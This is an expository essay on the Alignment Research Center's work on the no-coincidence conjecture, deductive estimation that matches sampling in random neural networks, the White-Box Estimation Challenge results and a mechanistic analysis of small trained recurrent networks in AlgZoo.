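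ARC gives another example, a circuit that ignores its first n bits and has no visible structure in how it treats the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ settings of those 2n bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating property P, so we'd expect one violation on average. The chance of no violations is about 1/e, or 37 percent. V has to accept all such circuits, because some of them do have property P and there may be no further explanation for it. In surprise accounting, the advice reduces the surprise from about 1.44 × 2ⁿ bits to 1.44 bits, and the remaining 1.44 bits are luck. V therefore verifies heuristic arguments, since the advice has to make the property plausible but doesn't have to prove it.

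### A version that turned out to be true

Before it turned to circuits, ARC tested the idea on triangles in graphs. In a random graph with three groups of n points, each pair of points from different groups is linked with a probability of about 1/√n. With 10,000 points in each group, that probability is 1/100 and the graph has about a million triangles. ARC treats a total well above n^1.75, which is ten million here, as an outrageous coincidence. V could count the triangles in polynomial time, so ARC allowed it only time proportional to the number of links.

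This version is true. Every triangle has one corner in the first group. With ten million triangles and 10,000 points in that group, some point must belong to at least 1,000 triangles, compared with about 100 for a typical point in a random graph. The advice specifies this point. V marks its neighbours, then goes through the list of links and counts those that join two marked points.

So an excess in the total always comes with an excess at some point that the advice can specify. We learn little from the result about computations whose structure might be spread out or disguised. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is hard to compute, but it was still too simple a setting to give an interesting principle, and ARC moved on to circuits.

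### Raising the 99 percent

The 99 percent figure is somewhat arbitrary. ARC suspects that V could reject all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. It also suspects that V could reduce the error below any chosen ε if the advice or the running time is allowed to grow as ε shrinks, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε.

Another researcher later proved a result of the second kind, subject to an extra assumption. A circuit is a false positive if it lacks property P but V accepts it with some advice. Deciding whether a circuit is a false positive is in NP, since the advice and an input that breaks the property together form a certificate. Deciding whether a circuit lacks property P is NP-complete, so a fast translation f can turn any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false positive. A stricter verifier can then require good advice for both C and f(C).

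If C has property P, it isn't a false positive, so f(C) has the property too and the stricter verifier accepts C. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks the property, and the stricter verifier rejects C unless f(C) is also a false positive. If this second check catches at least a fraction δ of the false positives, the error falls from 1 percent to at most (1 − δ) percent, and each further round multiplies that bound by 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, 22 rounds bring the error below 0.1 percent.

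The extra assumption is that some δ above zero works in every round. The researcher considered this reasonable but saw how it could fail. False positives share some feature with circuits that have property P, and the translation might preserve the feature that makes V accept them. Then f(C) would always be a false positive too, and the second check would catch nothing. The conjecture doesn't rule this out, because it limits V's mistakes only on random circuits, and the output of f is far from random. Translating through an unrelated problem might remove the misleading feature, but nobody has shown that it does.

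This result doesn't lead to NP = coNP, even if the assumption holds. Each round can raise the advice length and running time to a higher power, so they may no longer be polynomial by the time the error reaches zero. The researcher who proved the result was inclined to think the conjecture false.

### Random neural networks as a baseline

A no-coincidence principle for neural networks would need a similar baseline, a kind of random network whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson study very wide networks with random weights, scaled so that values neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. They find that whether such a network qualifies depends on its activation function σ, the simple function it applies to each value between layers.

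Suppose that the network's values on two different inputs are uncorrelated at some layer. At the next layer, their correlation is

(average of σ(z))² / average of σ(z)²,

where z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This is zero only if σ(z) averages to zero. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones alone, so its average is positive, about 0.40. The correlation rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. A deep random ReLU network therefore treats nearly all inputs alike, much like the ordinary circuits that ARC had to abandon.

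Another activation function, tanh, is symmetric around zero, so its outputs average to zero. In a random tanh network, the correlation between two inputs shrinks exponentially with depth, unless one is a multiple of the other. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU has a similar effect. Once the correlation is small, each layer of a network using this shifted ReLU multiplies it by about 0.73.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n values are all negative. As written, this doesn't seem surprising enough. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so a random network has one input that does so on average. By the estimate used for circuits, roughly 37 percent of random networks would have the property, and V couldn't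 accept all of these while rejecting 99 percent of random networks. If the property instead ruled out outputs whose first n/2 values are all negative, the expected number of inputs giving such outputs would rise to 2^(n/2), and the property would be rare.

This is a flaw in the statement of the conjecture, and the result about activation functions doesn't depend on it. Random networks are also a weaker baseline than random reversible circuits in one respect, because Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, while for random reversible circuits of polynomial size it is exponentially small. Networks might have to be exponentially wide to match that. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

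### Can something outrageous be true by luck?

The most direct objection is that some mathematical facts are true for no reason. A critic of ARC's conjecture pointed out that some patterns hold for a very long time before breaking, and that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. The critic argued that it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together.

ARC replied that a reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the primes.

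Many truths without short proofs are also unsurprising. Suppose a random logical formula has n true-or-false variables and 10n conditions, each of which rules out one of the eight settings of three variables. A given assignment of values satisfies each condition with probability 7/8, so the expected number of assignments that satisfy all of them is 2ⁿ × (7/8)¹⁰ⁿ, or about 0.53ⁿ. For large n, almost every such formula is therefore impossible to satisfy. Proofs that a particular formula can't be satisfied are usually exponentially long in resolution, a standard proof system. But we would expect a random formula with this many conditions to be impossible to satisfy, so the no-coincidence principle doesn't require an explanation.

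The critic doubted that accepting heuristic arguments would save the principle and cited Stephen Wolfram's view that for many simple systems, there is no quicker way to find out what they do than to run them. The critic also argued that arbitrary facts vastly outnumber tidy ones, and that mathematical taste is the best way anyone has to tell them apart.

ARC answered by counting how many coincidences to expect by chance. There are about a thousand statements that take 10 bits to specify. If each has a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and none of these needs an explanation. A statement that takes n bits to specify needs an explanation only if its chance of being true is much smaller than 2⁻ⁿ. ARC hopes this rule can replace the mathematical taste that Gowers's condition of naturalness seems to require.

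The critic expected this to fail too, because any formal system of heuristic arguments would have blind spots, as proof systems do, and these would look like coincidences. The critic added that most true statements are arbitrary, and that the principle seems reliable only because mathematicians choose to study those they find beautiful or interesting. The critic's example was a cellular automaton, specified by 15,000 bits, that is still running after 15,000 steps. By ARC's rule, however, its still running is an outrageous coincidence only if the probability of that was far below 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰.

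ARC chose property P to be so unlikely that no circuit of moderate size should have it by chance. Some larger circuits could, because there are so many possible circuits. For n = 10, the chance of P is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵, but there are more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ ways to choose the gates of a thousand-gate circuit. However, only about a million inputs end in ten zeros, so V can check every one. In general, some circuit is likely to have P by chance only once the number of gates is roughly comparable to 2ⁿ, and V can then check all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit.

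This counting seems to me a good answer to the objection from luck, and the tolerance for false positives also helps with unprovable truths. If a circuit has property P only because some unprovable statement is true, V may be able to accept it because of its unusual design, without settling the statement, as it can with the circuits built from D. But the counting doesn't show that one verifier can recognise every kind of structure that produces the property. Each circuit might have the property for a different reason, and there might be no common language for stating them all. When ARC's researchers sampled small reversible circuits that have property P, the structure responsible was immediately obvious. But small circuits have little room for complicated reasons, so this is weak evidence for the claim about large ones.

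### Objections from cryptography and complexity theory

Cryptography can be used to hide structure on purpose. Dunbar and Aaronson note that, in the worst case, an AI model can be obfuscated so that studying its internals reveals little. Someone could likewise build a circuit with property P and scramble it until it looked random. This alone doesn't refute the conjecture, which requires only that good advice exist. The builder could supply the original circuit and a record of the scrambling as advice, and V could repeat the steps to check that they produce the scrambled circuit. A counterexample would have to be a circuit that has P for a reason nobody could state briefly, including its builder.

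Complexity theory gives grounds for an objection, because ARC's conjecture is very close to NP = coNP. By ARC's own account, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The circuits built from D show that the difference between 99 percent and 100 percent matters, since ARC's verifier can handle them easily even though they are the hardest cases for a perfect verifier. This removes one reason to reject the conjecture but gives little reason to believe it. ARC acknowledges that its own reason for believing it is unusual for the field, because it rests on Gowers's intuition about coincidences.

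Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of October 2026, and doing either would be very difficult. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture is true, provided fewer than 1 percent of random circuits have property P. A refutation would therefore show that NP and coNP differ. This would also settle the famous question of whether NP equals the complexity class P, which contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

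A refutation would also have to show indirectly that every possible verifier misses some circuit, without identifying circuits that provably have property P. If someone described an infinite family of circuits and proved that every member has P, that proof would have a fixed length, so with small changes it could serve as the advice for any circuit in the family.

ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they probably can't rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. ARC still thinks someone could find a specific verifier that probably works. Finding one would be more useful to ARC than a proof that some verifier exists, because it would be a step towards the formal system of heuristic arguments that ARC has wanted since 2022.

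### What the conjecture would and wouldn't give ARC

Even if good advice always exists, finding it may be infeasible. Gowers challenges his readers to find the two prime factors of 35,873,023. Finding them takes longer than multiplying 5,347 by 6,709 to check the answer, and nobody knows a practical way to factor such a number when it has thousands of digits. V only checks advice, so the conjecture doesn't provide a way to find it. ARC would need some other source of advice for a trained network, such as the training process.

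The advice also might not be an explanation. ARC wants V to evaluate a circuit based on its structure, but the conjecture requires only that V's outputs be correct, and some verifier might achieve this using advice that has no natural meaning. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason like this than false for an unsatisfying reason.

ARC has said that its belief in its whole research programme depends at least partly on its belief in the conjecture. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network would, and ARC expects this to have a full explanation because it expects all surprising mathematical structure to have one. If the conjecture is false, ARC might stop believing that networks can be explained in its sense and change direction. When ARC published the conjecture, it had not worked on it directly for some time.

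I think the programme depends more on the broader intuition than on the conjecture itself. Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is false, that is evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. But a refutation would only have to show that every verifier misses some circuits, and those could be extremely rare and quite unlike anything training produces.

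A reader urged ARC to show that its abstract conjecture implies the result it wants, and sketched a version for transformers in which the surprising property is a low average error at predicting text. But the verifier V could estimate that error by running the transformer on a few hundred samples. Random transformers would do badly on almost all of them, so V could reject random transformers without any advice, as it could in ARC's first version of the conjecture, for circuits. Property P is closer to the claim that a network never produces a catastrophic output, which no practical number of samples can establish.

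## Can deductive estimates do as well as sampling?

The no-coincidence conjecture is about whether an explanation exists, not about how accurate estimates based on it would be. The matching sampling principle, which ARC's researchers adopted in 2025, takes the accuracy of sampling as the standard for those estimates.

### The principle

If the output of a network varies with variance V from one random input to the next, the average of N random runs has a mean squared error of V/N. ARC writes the number of runs as 1/ε², so ε = 0.01 means 10,000 runs and a mean squared error of V/10,000. In its first version, the principle was that every architecture M has an estimator G that can match this. For any weights θ, there is some advice π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε above 0:

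- G takes no more time than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- G's squared error is at most ε²V.
- G is mechanistic.

Without the third condition, G could simply sample. A mechanistic G may run the network on some inputs, but it can't treat those inputs as representative of the rest. ARC's quick test is whether the algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, though ARC warns that this test isn't entirely correct. For example, an algorithm that averages the network's output over a fixed, evenly spaced grid of inputs uses no randomness, yet it still treats the grid points as representative of the inputs between them. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on ARC's problem, says that "mechanistic" intuitively means "feels pretty different from sampling".

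The first version also has a loophole. The advice is supposed to describe the network's structure, but it could just contain the answer, which G would then copy. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. G has to estimate the average over x for a context drawn at random after the advice is fixed. The second condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

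If c has 100 bits, it can take about 10³⁰ values, and no advice of the permitted length can list the answer for each one. The advice could contain the answer for a network that ignores c, but the principle covers every architecture, including those in which the answer depends heavily on c. G only has to be accurate on average over c. If it had to be accurate for every c, someone could choose a c that encodes an arbitrarily difficult program, and G would have to estimate that program's output without any advice about it.

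G doesn't have to check its advice, unlike the verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose each setting of θ gives an unrelated random function, and someone picks the θ whose average output is furthest from one half. The advice can include the fact that this average is unusually far from one half, but there may be no short way to show this. If the advice had to be verifiable, G would need more time by a factor of the length of θ, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical.

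### Why ARC expects it to hold

ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits and one output bit. Mean propagation estimates its average output as 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. If the outputs were independent coin flips, their average over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs would typically differ from 0.5 by about 2⁻⁵¹, so chance would not plausibly explain a gap of 0.01. Sampling can detect the gap after about 10,000 runs, because the gap is then two standard errors.

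The reason might be that different gates reuse the same inputs, as in the earlier three-input circuit. The advice can include this fact, and G can then correct its estimate without running the circuit.

Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first ten bits. That leaves 1,024 distinct cases, and the average of 1,024 coin flips typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.016, so an average of 0.49 is unremarkable. Given only the advice that the other 90 bits don't matter, G runs the circuit once for each setting of the ten bits and gets the exact average, whereas an estimate from 1,024 random runs would typically be off by about 0.016.

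If G is limited to 512 runs, it checks 512 of the settings and assumes an average of one half for the others. The unchecked outputs contribute a mean squared error of 512 × ¼ / 1,024², or about 0.00012. Sampling 512 settings at random gives an error of ¼ / 512, or about 0.00049, which is four times as large. G's advantage in this circuit is greater with any other number of runs below 1,024. ARC expects many systems to have a range of compute budgets in which even the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling, so it conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. It hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

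ARC reasons that if G is still less accurate than sampling after reading the advice, the advice must have left out some of the structure. But the principle also requires the explanation to be short and G to be able to use it in the time allowed. The ten-bit example easily meets both requirements, because one sentence describes the structure and using it takes no extra work. The example doesn't rule out other structures that are easy to state but take a lot of computation to reason from.

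One bold implication of the principle, according to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, is that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules and each network's strengths and weaknesses, without having them play.

### Deduction and projection

Most of ARC's methods are deduction-projection estimators. They divide a long computation into steps and keep a simplified description of its state. At each step, deduction calculates how the description changes, and projection simplifies the result to keep it manageable. Gabriel Wu's estimate for the small transformer, with its repeated regrouping into ten bins, fits this pattern.

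ARC has tried these estimators on problems whose parameters are all random. Such problems need no advice, because nobody has selected the parameters and there is no special structure to point out. In one group of problems, the goal is to estimate the average over x of a product F(c₁, x) × … × F(c_k, x), where the c's are random but known.

One problem of this type is to estimate what fraction of directions lies in all k half-spaces defined by k random vectors in n dimensions. The half-space defined by a vector v contains every x for which v·x is at least 0. The fraction is also the chance that all k output neurons of a one-layer network are active at once. Each half-space contains half of all directions, so presuming independence gives an estimate of 1/2ᵏ. The true fraction also depends on the angles between the vectors.

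The method is easiest to see with two unit vectors. Since only the direction of x matters, we can draw each of its coordinates from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first factor is a step function, equal to 1 inside the first half-space and 0 outside it. The projection replaces this function with the straight line that fits it best,

1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π).

Multiplying this line by the second step function and averaging gives 1/4 + ρ/(2π), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If the angle is 60 degrees, ρ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.330. The true value is 1/3, and the presumption of independence alone gives 0.25.

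For more vectors, ARC's algorithm multiplies in one step function at a time, each time replacing the product with the best-fitting polynomial of degree d or less, where d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, with time for a million samples, d is 3. Each polynomial has roughly nᵈ coefficients. Fitting them by ordinary regression would be too slow, so ARC writes the polynomials in a form that makes the calculation faster.

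The projection can be this drastic because the remaining factors are drawn at random from a known distribution. ARC can therefore calculate which features of the current function are likely to affect the final average, and keep only those.

The same approach works for counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas, the lists of three-variable conditions discussed earlier. Conditions that share variables are correlated, and the estimator accounts for this as it multiplies in each condition. For both half-spaces and 3-SAT, ARC says its methods match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

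ARC has had less success with permanents. In 2025 it included random matrices with entries of −1 and 1 among its solved cases, but it later noted that matching sampling on them is trivial. An n × n permanent is a sum of n! products, and for these matrices any two products are uncorrelated. The average of the products therefore has a variance of only 1/n!, so guessing 0 is more accurate than sampling with any feasible number of samples. Permanents of random matrices with entries of 0 and 1 are harder because products that share entries are correlated. ARC says it is "further behind" on these.

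Even the half-space method depends on the vectors being equally likely to point in any direction. ARC has no general solution for distributions that favour some directions, or for vectors chosen by a learning algorithm.

### Cumulant propagation in wide random networks

ARC's most detailed result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to each value. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, every layer has n neurons, and each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The paper's algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates the average of each output over normally distributed inputs. Most earlier theory of wide random networks, including Dunbar and Aaronson's work, instead fixes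 the inputs and studies how the outputs vary over possible weights.

The algorithm describes the values in each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages of single values, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants measure how far the joint distribution is from normal. In a wide random network, each value before the activation function is a sum of many small contributions, so its distribution is close to normal and the higher cumulants are mostly small. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to some order K and drops the rest. Other researchers had already propagated averages and covariances through networks, and ARC extended the method to any order and analysed its error.

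The inputs have known cumulants. Multiplying the inputs by a weight matrix W changes these cumulants by an exact rule. For example, the mean vector μ becomes Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.

The activation function is harder, and for this the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the function as a sum of polynomials suited to normally distributed inputs. Stopping the sum early gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error. For an input z with mean 0 and variance 1, the expansion of ReLU begins

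ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

The coefficients determine how cumulants change. If two neurons receive normal inputs with variance 1 and covariance ρ, the covariance of their outputs is ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) plus smaller terms. At width 256, ρ is typically around 1/16, so the first term is about 0.016 and the second about 0.0003. Dropping everything after the first term therefore adds little error.

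The same shortcut fails for a neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance. Then ρ is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of the true 0.341. This error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. ARC's algorithm therefore also expands powers of the activation function, such as ReLU(z)², and uses them to calculate what ARC calls power cumulants. With K = 2, this gives the exact variance of a neuron's output when its input is normal. For odd K, the algorithm also tracks one number that summarises part of the next order, which for K = 1 is the sum of the variances.

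With these two additions, the algorithm's mean squared error falls roughly as 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. When ARC's researchers removed both to test whether they were necessary, the error stopped falling with width and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

One run of a network of width n takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². ARC's researchers proved that the basic algorithm matches this. A faster version compresses the largest table of cumulants and takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less than sampling. This result requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n².

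The condition arises because K has to be a whole number. With K = 2, the algorithm takes about n³ operations and has an error of about 1/n². Sampling needs n⁴ operations for the same error, so the algorithm is n times faster. But an error only slightly below 1/n also requires K = 2, and sampling achieves that error with about n³ operations too.

The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. The experiments used ReLU, with up to 12 hidden layers, and treated averages over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples as the true values. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of operations. With 4 hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times better. With 8 hidden layers, the estimates became worse than sampling when K reached 4, the highest order tested.

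ARC's researchers conjecture that the error for a network with L hidden layers of width n is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. If K is 4, going from 4 layers to 8 would multiply this bound by 16, while the error of sampling doesn't increase with depth. Doubling the width would cancel the increase, so these methods suit wide, shallow networks. In narrow networks, a higher K can make the estimate worse.

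The advantage is also measured in arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's count leaves out redundant operations that its current code still performs, and some steps that make up a small share of the operations take most of the running time. ARC expects better code to fix this.

The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it can also guide training. ARC tried this with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. It trained a student of width 8 to match a random teacher of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers, by reducing an estimate of the student's average error instead of its errors on sampled inputs. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with similar computation per step, possibly because the student's weights stop being random as it learns and the accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights. The paper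 also uses the method to estimate the probability of rare outputs, where its advantage over sampling grows as the outputs become rarer.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine-learning contests, opened the problem to outside competitors. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average value of each neuron over normally distributed inputs, within a limit on operations. The program may use sampling, deduction or both. Its score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the fraction of the allowed operations it used. Fractions below one half count as one half. A program that exceeds the limit on a network is scored as if it had answered zero for every neuron.

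The networks changed between rounds, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

| Round | Width | Layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

The compute limit in each round allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The organisers expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to avoid sampling entirely. In Phase 1, however, AIcrowd found that the best-performing methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation, reducing the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. Under ARC's conjecture, this lowers the error bound by a factor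 of 8ᴷ, or 512 when K is 3.

Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026, and the winners will be announced on 15 November, according to a participant's forum post. The organisers will rank the final entries on networks that no competitor has seen. They were still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when they opened Phase 2, so the details below come from competitors' own reports and the public leaderboard rather than official results.

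The leading published entries in Phase 1 ran the network on a fixed set of inputs instead of random ones. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than plain Monte Carlo sampling with such a set. Multiplying an input to these networks by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the entries only had to choose good directions. They usually did this with a mathematical construction that spreads up to 66,048 directions very evenly.

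*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a competitor's survey of the published methods made with help from a language model, reports that many entries also used the network's structure to save work. These entries ran a small trial to find neurons that rarely or never became active, then left them out of the main calculation. One of the best also used deduction to estimate the averages partway through the network, with a method related to cumulant propagation, and used the difference between these and the sampled averages to correct its final answer. The correction reduced the error by 17.6 percent, and the entry scored about seven times better than plain sampling.

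The same team also submitted the best estimator of the cumulant type that jamesrahenry describes. It rebuilt an approximation of the fourth-order cumulants at each layer from a few numbers instead of tracking them all. After 32 layers, its error was 48 percent lower than that of ARC's method with K = 4, and it used roughly 1/200 of the compute. But its error was still about eight times higher than that of the fixed directions, and its score was about two and a half times worse than plain sampling's. Two entries at the top of the leaderboard scored much better than any published method could explain, and the organisers removed both.

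The leading published entries used the network's structure mainly to run it with less compute or to get more accurate estimates from running it. Using the fixed directions would pass ARC's quick test for a mechanistic method, because choosing them requires no randomness. But it still relies on the assumption that unseen inputs behave like the ones that were run, and ARC's definition is meant to exclude methods that rely on this assumption.

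This outcome counts against the organisers' expectation about which methods would lead, but it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because ARC had already said that it didn't know how to match sampling in very deep networks. In another experiment in the survey, a competitor replaced the estimated averages and covariances at every layer with their true values and scored better than any published entry. Averages and covariances therefore seem to contain enough information, and the problem seems to be that estimates of them become less accurate over 32 layers. The organisers chose the new shape for Phase 2 to make cumulant methods more competitive, so a win for one of them would leave the problem of deep, narrow networks unsolved.

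### Whether better sampling changes the comparison

Plain Monte Carlo sampling is an easy baseline to beat. A reader of ARC's 2025 report pointed out that importance sampling and similar methods can be much more accurate. Importance sampling draws the most informative inputs more often and corrects the average to account for this. ARC tested quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It was at most about ten times better than plain sampling, a much smaller gain than cumulant propagation achieved in shallow networks.

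ARC replied that sophisticated sampling methods do better by exploiting structure in the function, which a mechanistic estimator can exploit too. It also argued that the principle almost guarantees that a mechanistic estimator can match them. Suppose a sampling method takes a network and some random coin flips and returns an unbiased estimate. We can treat the method as a new network whose inputs are the coin flips. Its average output is the number we want, and its variance is the method's mean squared error. With ε = 1, the principle then implies that some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate in the time it takes to run the method once.

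ARC says "almost" because the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture. Each setting of a sampling method, such as the number of inputs it draws, gives a new architecture, and ARC would need one estimator for all of them. The argument also assumes the principle, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that deduction can match even plain sampling.

The reader answered that what matters is using structure, whether or not the method samples. Phase 1 of the challenge supports this view, at least for accuracy in estimating a single average. ARC's preference for pure deduction depends more on its other aims, such as estimating the probability of failures that don't appear in any sample.

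### What random weights leave untested

All these experiments used random networks, whose only structure came from their architecture and from chance. The advice π was empty, so the experiments didn't test the claim that a short description of a network's structure is enough to match sampling. ARC studies random networks partly because training starts from a random network, so a method for trained networks has to work on random ones too.

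Training selects weights for their combined effect, so high-order cumulants that are negligible in a random network may become important in a trained one. A method that drops them could miss what the network learned. Recurrent networks pose another difficulty because they apply the same weights at every step. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs, because interesting structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance.

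The inputs were also unusually simple, because cumulant propagation started from a normal distribution whose cumulants are all known exactly. Developers usually have only examples, such as text written by people, and no formula for the distribution that produced them. ARC's researchers list handling such inputs as an open problem, along with handling networks with learned weights.

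## Can explanations of trained networks be found?

Training gives networks structure that ARC's methods for random networks don't take into account. To find out how hard that structure is to explain, ARC's researchers trained very small networks on simple tasks and tried to account for everything these networks do. In January 2026 they released AlgZoo, a collection of these networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. ARC argues that fully understanding a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions.

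### Three networks that find the second-largest number

The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers and return the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks and read one number at a time. Each network stores a list h of hidden values, which all start at 0. When it reads a number x, it changes them to

h_new = ReLU(A·h_old + b·x),

where A is a matrix of weights and b is a list of weights. After the last number, a third set of weights converts h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

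The smallest of the three has two hidden values and 10 weights. It reads only two numbers, so its task is to pick the smaller one, and it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC wrote a perfect version by hand that shows how such a network can work, with b = (1, −1) and the rows of A equal to (−1, 1) and (1, −1). If the network reads 3 and then 5, its hidden values are (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The first hidden value is finally the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the other is the amount by which it falls short. The network then gives the smaller number the higher score.

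The trained weights do this only approximately. Let x₀ and x₁ be the two numbers, and let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. Δ should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, Δ is piecewise linear. The plane of all pairs (x₀, x₁) divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge

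Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and differ from wedge to wedge.

If one number is positive and the other negative, Δ always has the right sign. If both have the same sign, whether Δ has the right sign depends on the sizes of a₀ and a₁. In the four wedges that lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, ARC only had to check which coefficient is larger. For example, if both numbers are positive and x₁ is larger, Δ is negative as long as a₁ is larger than a₀.

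The remaining two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, so Δ has the right sign for every pair there only if the two coefficients are equal. In the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only in two thin slivers, between the line x₀ = x₁ and the line where Δ is 0. Together the slivers take up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of a full circle. Pairs of normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so this is also the error rate, about 1 in 13,000. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

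ARC also added up the surprise in this explanation. Checking the signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of the four entries of A has absolute value above or below 1, contributes 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four wedges adds 4 bits, and their near equality in the other two adds 11 bits per wedge. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. The 4 bits look redundant, because those comparisons follow from the earlier checks on A, but a total of 36 wouldn't change ARC's conclusion that it fully understands this network.

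Analysing the pieces one by one works only for tiny networks, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth, which here is the length of the list. The second network takes three numbers as input, has four hidden values and 32 parameters, and is 98.5 percent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in its weights to avoid analysing every piece separately. The resulting accuracy estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the first. The analysis also let ARC write an improved version by hand that is 99.99 percent accurate.

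### The network with 432 parameters

The third network takes ten numbers as input, has 16 hidden values and is 95.3 percent accurate. It has far too many pieces to check, so ARC looked for hidden neurons with a recognisable function.

Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit that tracks the largest number so far (or 0, if every number has been negative). At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the two neurons' old values, and neuron 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. After the numbers 3, 1 and 7, neuron 2 is 3 and neuron 4 is 4, which add up to 7.

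Neuron 7 uses this circuit to compute the largest number so far minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 compute nearly the same thing, but neuron 6 leaves the second most recent number out of the maximum and neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent. Such leave-one-out maxima are useful for the task because they determine both where the largest number is and how large the second-largest is. In the list 3, 9, 5, the maximum is still 9 if we leave out the 3 or the 5, but it falls to 5 if we leave out the 9. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99 percent accurate.

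However, the handmade network needs 22 hidden neurons, while the trained one has only 16. ARC hasn't matched most of the trained neurons to anything in the handmade version. Most of the 11 neurons it hasn't explained have many strong connections, which makes them hard to analyse separately. Its descriptions of the other five are approximations, and their errors matter more for more complex neurons. ARC's findings make it plausible that the network does well, but they don't yield a figure of 95.3 percent rather than 90 or 99.

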